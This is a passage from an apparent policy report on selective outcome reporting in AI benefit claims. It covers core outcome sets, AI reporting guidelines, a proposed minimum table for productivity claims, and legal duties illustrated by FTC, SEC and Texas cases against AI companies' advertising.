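Registration commits a developer to reporting the outcomes it chose, but doesn't require it to choose any that measure downsides. Even the sample registration leaves out pay, hiring and electricity. The company in the earlier case registered only minutes saved. If it published exactly that, a check like COMPare's would find nothing wrong.

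Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Trials of the same disease measured different outcomes, so reviewers could not combine their results, and each team could pick outcomes that suited its treatment. One remedy is a *core outcome set*, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report, though trialists may add others. Researchers usually start by collecting the outcomes that earlier studies used. Patients, doctors and others then rate the importance of each outcome over several rounds, with each participant shown the others' ratings between rounds, and the list is settled at a final meeting.

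Rheumatoid arthritis trials have had an agreed list of outcomes since the early 1990s. It includes tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical function, overall ratings by patient and doctor, and a blood test for inflammation. A review by Kirkham and colleagues (2017) found that about four-fifths of completed drug trials with available results reported the full set. A company whose drug reduces swelling but leaves patients in pain would find it hard to omit the pain results from a trial report, because specialists expect to see them.

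With an agreed list, readers also know which outcomes a company should have measured, so they can learn more from an omission. They may still overlook it, as receivers did in Farina and Leccese's experiment, so a report should include every outcome on the list, with "not measured" and a reason where there is no figure.

An agreed list of outcomes can still be selective, because the people who write it decide which harms to include. If the list doesn't also specify metrics, researchers can choose which measure to report. For example, "time saved" could be a worker's estimate or a figure from a log.

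### Reporting rules for AI in health

Health researchers also have reporting guidelines for studies of AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. These include the version of the AI system, how researchers selected and handled its input data, how people used its output, and any analysis of its errors. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial plans.

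CHEERS-AI (2024) does the same for economic evaluations, which compare a treatment's costs with its health benefits. It builds on a general checklist that already covers whose costs the analysts counted and how the effects differ between groups. For AI note-taking tools, stating whose costs they counted would show whether the analysts treated higher bills as income for the clinic, a cost to the insurer, or both.

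These guidelines make omissions easier to spot, but they mostly cover how researchers describe what they did. A trial of a diagnostic tool could follow CONSORT-AI closely and never measure whether patients recovered. Claims of benefit need both a core outcome set, which determines what researchers measure, and a reporting guideline, which lets readers judge how well they measured it.

### A minimum list for productivity claims

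A core outcome set for productivity claims might begin with seven rows:

| Outcome | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Net time | Time per finished task, including checking and correction by everyone involved |
| Quality | Errors in finished work, judged by people who don't know whether AI helped |
| Output | Finished work per hour for the whole team |
| Pay and jobs | Changes in pay, hours and hiring, including the hiring of beginners |
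| Skills | Performance of the same kind of work without AI after at least three months |
| Costs | Licences, training and electricity |
| Use | Share of people offered the tool who used it, with results for everyone offered it |

Where the numbers allow, researchers should also report each row separately for the main groups of workers.

None of the productivity studies described earlier would fill every row of the table. METR's first trial measured net time, and the Danish study measured pay and hours. Shen and Tamkin measured time and skills, but tested skills immediately after the task. These are still some of the best studies available, so rejecting a study because it leaves rows blank would be a mistake.

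The list should apply to claims instead. A researcher who measures only net time can publish that result and make a claim about net time. A company that says its assistant makes workers better off, or a critic who says that AI makes them worse off, should show the whole table, combining several studies if necessary.

A real list would need agreement among developers, employers, workers and customers, since each group has reasons to favour some outcomes over others. Some outcomes may take little work to report. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt, a worker who sends 50 prompts a day uses 12 watt-hours, about as much as a 12-watt lamp uses in an hour. One line on energy use from the supplier might be enough for a text tool like this, while a tool that makes video would need more.

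### Objections

A plan can include a rule for product updates, as the sample registration does. This helps answer developers, who can object that AI products change too fast for a fixed plan. Thomas and colleagues' 20 models came out over less than ten months, about one every 15 days, so the four companies could release five or six models during a 12-week trial. Gemini changed version during the trial in Sierra Leone. Vaccaro's template also allows staged plans, in which researchers might state, for example, that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies, and they list evaluation systems that keep track of versions among the emerging solutions. If a product changes so much that a 12-week result no longer describes it, an advertisement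 based on an older survey is also out of date.

Trade secrets justify withholding some details. Canada's industry department, ISED, takes a reasonable approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. NIST is working with OpenMined, which develops software for analysing data without its owner handing it over, and hopes to learn how to measure effects such as productivity gains while protecting intellectual property.

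These arrangements can protect a customer's documents or a developer's code. They don't justify hiding an error rate, which reveals little about how a product works. ISED's reasons for withholding information are to prevent misuse and to keep test questions from leaking, and they don't depend on whether the score is good. A company worried about rivals could keep its registration private until launch, as some registries allow. The registry should then at least show that a sealed plan exists. Otherwise, a company could lodge several plans and reveal only the one that matched its results.

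Preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, though some researchers worry that fixed plans would discourage unexpected discoveries. If the trial of the assistant happened to show that new staff asked their colleagues fewer questions, the company could report this as exploratory and test it in the next trial. Readers would then know that it was one of many patterns the company might have noticed, and so a poor basis for a headline number.

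Researchers in a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams said that preregistration could lengthen projects and add stress, though on the whole they recommended it. Horton and others argue that registering makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this is a reason to register, because cheap, quick experiments are the easiest to repeat until they give the desired result.

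Measuring more outcomes costs more than writing a plan, but the cost is often small compared with the purchase. In the sample trial, a one-hour test of unaided skill for all 400 case workers would cost $16,000 at $40 an hour, while their licences would cost $144,000 a year at $30 a month each. Smaller companies could do less, and ISED accepts that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's likely impact. A start-up with ten customers might fill in two rows, mark the other five "not measured", and claim only what those two rows support.

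## Legal duties to support and disclose benefit claims

No general law requires a company to publish a table showing which outcomes it did not measure, but some laws impose duties that affect benefit claims. A *substantiation duty* requires a company to have evidence for what it says. A *half-truth rule* forbids it from leaving out facts if the omission would make its statement misleading. A *publication duty* requires it to publish specified facts, whatever it advertises.

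Take the company that advertises a saving of 40 minutes a day and knows that its users spend 35 minutes checking and fixing the results:

| Duty | What the company must do | What it can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | Have evidence for the 40 minutes before advertising them | Any outcome that the claim neither mentions nor implies |
| Half-truth rule | Disclose the 35 minutes, if customers would take the 40 as a net saving | Pay, skills and electricity, unless the advertisement gives a false impression of them |
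| Publication | Report every outcome on the list | Any outcome that lawmakers left off the list |

The half-truth rule comes closest to a ban on selective outcome reporting, but it mostly applies to omissions that change the meaning of the published figure. Only a duty to publish can make a company measure an outcome it would rather not discuss.

### Evidence behind an advertisement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* states that an advertiser making an objective claim needs a "reasonable basis" for it, consisting of competent and reliable evidence, at the time it makes the claim. If an advertiser says that "studies show" a benefit, the FTC expects it to have at least the level of support it claims. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required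 depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts would consider adequate.

A company that says its assistant "saves" 40 minutes needs evidence that users save that much time. Saying instead that users "report" the saving may not remove the need for this evidence, because the FTC's endorsement guides treat customers' statements about how well a product works as claims by the advertiser.

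The FTC has applied the rule to several AI products. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Guessing would score 50% if half the test passages were written by AI. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing. The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence but not to publish it.

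In another case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The duty to substantiate claims can therefore apply to a company that never measured an outcome, but only if the company made a claim about that outcome in its advertising. It is also unclear how good the evidence must be. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims are still developing.

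### True statements that mislead

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove intent. However, it distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions, in which the seller has said nothing that the missing fact would correct. It generally doesn't treat pure omissions as deceptive.

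The clearest precedent for selective reporting is the FTC's case against POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company. POM advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque based on a study of 19 patients, although a later trial of 289 people had found no significant overall difference by its end. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertisements were deceptive. An AI company that advertised its one successful pilot and did not disclose a larger failed one would take a similar risk.

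American securities law has a similar rule for statements to investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The court illustrated a half-truth with a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert. Not telling them at all would be a pure omission. Other provisions penalise companies for leaving out information that the law specifically requires, including in the documents they file before selling shares to the public.

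The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used these powers in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that most orders required human intervention, which Presto had not disclosed. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Anthropic's figure for growth in code per engineer appeared in a securities filing, so these rules apply to it. That does not mean the figure is misleading, since it can be an accurate count of code. Securities law protects investors, not everyone a product affects. If a product erodes the skills of a customer's staff, the loss might matter a great deal to them but have very little effect on the value of the developer's shares.

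### The error rate in hospital summaries

The 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies shows how much can depend on the definition of one metric. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in an AI's output. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

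According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate meant severe errors per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54. If it meant severe errors per statement, and each summary contained 20 statements, the limit would be 1,080. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe, who looks for them, and whether an error still counts after a doctor corrects it.

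Reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly selected summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that their true rate was below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

The Texas Attorney General said an investigation had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The state did not publish a corrected rate, and no court decided who was right.

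The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance" with no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). When Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, an independent auditor can substantiate the claim, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also disclose known risks of error, according to State AG Report. The terms last five years, but the company can ask the state to end them after one.

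With the definition and method, a hospital can tell whether "severe error" means a wrong drug or any wrong fact, and can ask for an error rate that suits its needs. But the agreement doesn't require Pieces to choose a more useful metric or to report how long doctors spend checking the summaries.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers. In October 2026 it sent them document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that these cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies have received similar demands.

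The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not mean it has found a violation. The inquiry mainly concerns safety, so it may never examine claims about productivity or health. But it could let officials compare a company's marketing with its internal documents, much as Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with regulators' files on antidepressants. Unless the FTC sues or publishes its findings, the public may never see the comparison.

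### Europe's rules on environmental claims

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) strengthens an existing law against misleading consumers. It bans vague environmental claims such as "green" or "climate friendly" unless the product has recognised excellent environmental performance or the seller explains the claim clearly in the same place. It also bans sellers from calling a product climate neutral on the grounds that they paid to offset emissions elsewhere. Promises about future environmental performance need a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

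The directive's ban most relevant to selective reporting is on claims about a whole product or business that are true of only one part. One of its examples is a product advertised as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. A company could face a similar objection if it advertised its chatbot as good for the climate on the grounds that a separate forecasting program saves energy.

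Sellers must also avoid misleading consumers about a product's "social characteristics". The directive's preamble gives examples such as wages and working conditions in the supply chain, which could include those of people who label data for an AI model. Under the preamble, the term can also cover a product's social impact more broadly. In its *Questions & Answers* (2026), the European Commission says sellers should be able to provide evidence for factual claims on these subjects. The directive doesn't require a company to say anything about its data workers if it makes no claim about them.

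The rules apply only to marketing aimed at consumers, although individual countries may extend them to sales between businesses. The Commission says that sustainability reports are typically outside their scope, but the rules apply if a company uses a figure from such a report in a consumer advertisement. Most of the productivity claims that AI companies make to employers, and much of what they tell investors about the climate, therefore fall outside the rules.

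The EU's updated anti-greenwashing rules took effect on 27 September 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). But a directive binds companies through national laws, and many countries missed the 27 March deadline for passing them. The European Outdoor Group reports that the Commission opened proceedings against 20 member states for failing to notify it of complete legislation. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies have no clear way to prove their claims true. A companion law on how to verify environmental claims stalled in 2025.

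### What AI laws make developers publish

Laws written specifically for AI contain more publication duties, but these mostly concern safety:

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documents on request, including known or estimated energy use |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable models of companies that sign it | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The fuller framework and reports |
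| California's SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar safety information from large developers | Critical safety incidents |

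None of these duties requires a developer to publish the evidence for a benefit claim, or to show which groups gain and lose. SB 53 requires a developer to state a model's intended uses, but the developer could list tutoring without showing that pupils learn more. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. A misleading claim about hours saved would fall under ordinary consumer or securities law.

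Companies must prepare the European documents on energy even if they have stopped publishing environmental figures, so these documents could fill one of the gaps in developers' accounts. However, the AI Act does not require companies to publish them, and the code only encourages signatories to consider doing so.

The part of the AI Act closest to distributional accounting applies to certain organisations that use high-risk systems, such as public bodies and banks evaluating people's credit. They must assess which groups a system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. These duties will not apply before December 2027. The assessment does not cover gains. The organisation sends it to a regulator, and only public bodies must also put a summary in a public database.

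### Independent audits and access to data

An auditor can check facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether a company surveyed 9,000 workers and reported all their answers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits concern safety, but regulators could use them as a model for auditing benefit claims. Auditors would need a fixed list of outcomes to check those claims against. Ernst & Young reviewed both of Google's totals for emissions from purchased energy, and Google still chose which one to emphasise. The audited company also usually chooses and pays the auditor.

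Access to data lets researchers ask questions that a company didn't ask. Outsiders could reanalyse METR's second programming trial because METR published the data, but they can't do this for the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study serious risks to society. A similar right for AI systems could cover their effects on work and learning.

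Neither remedy can recover an outcome that nobody recorded. A researcher with complete access to a chatbot's logs would still have to test its users to find out whether they had lost a skill.

### The case against wider duties

Evidence costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. An independent test that costs $50,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $500,000 a year, and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FTC's rule has no revenue threshold, but it takes the cost of testing into account. A wider publication duty could include a revenue threshold and also allow for testing costs.

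Strict rules can also suppress useful information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites cereal advertisements with health claims, which led competitors to publicise the nutritional qualities of their own products. It argues that regulators should weigh the small harm if such a claim is false against the large benefit if it is true. This is a good reason to demand less evidence for a cheap, harmless product, but a much weaker reason to do so for software that summarises hospital records.

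American companies could also challenge wider duties under the First Amendment, though it does not protect deceptive advertising. Courts also generally let governments require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if these are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A duty to print an error rate beside a claim of accuracy would probably meet that test, but a duty to judge whether a product has been fair to workers might not. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated social media companies' free speech rights by requiring them to report how they handled hate speech and similar content.

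In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating undisclosed steering of a chatbot's answers as likely deception. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that what the agency calls steering is protected editing. Yet the article approves of the DoNotPay case and contrasts the proposal with the Workado order. A critic of the FTC can therefore accept a duty to support factual claims about what a product does.

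A more practical problem is that companies may respond to legal risk by saying and measuring less. A company may replace a figure such as "saves 40 minutes" with "gives people their time back", which is harder to test. It may also avoid measuring errors, because an internal study could later become evidence against it. The substantiation duty and the half-truth rule both encourage this to some extent, because they apply to what companies say. A company could not escape a publication duty by saying less, and lawmakers could protect companies that report unfavourable results in good faith.

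A publication duty can produce very little information if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Legal duties to report such differences between groups are rare. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.
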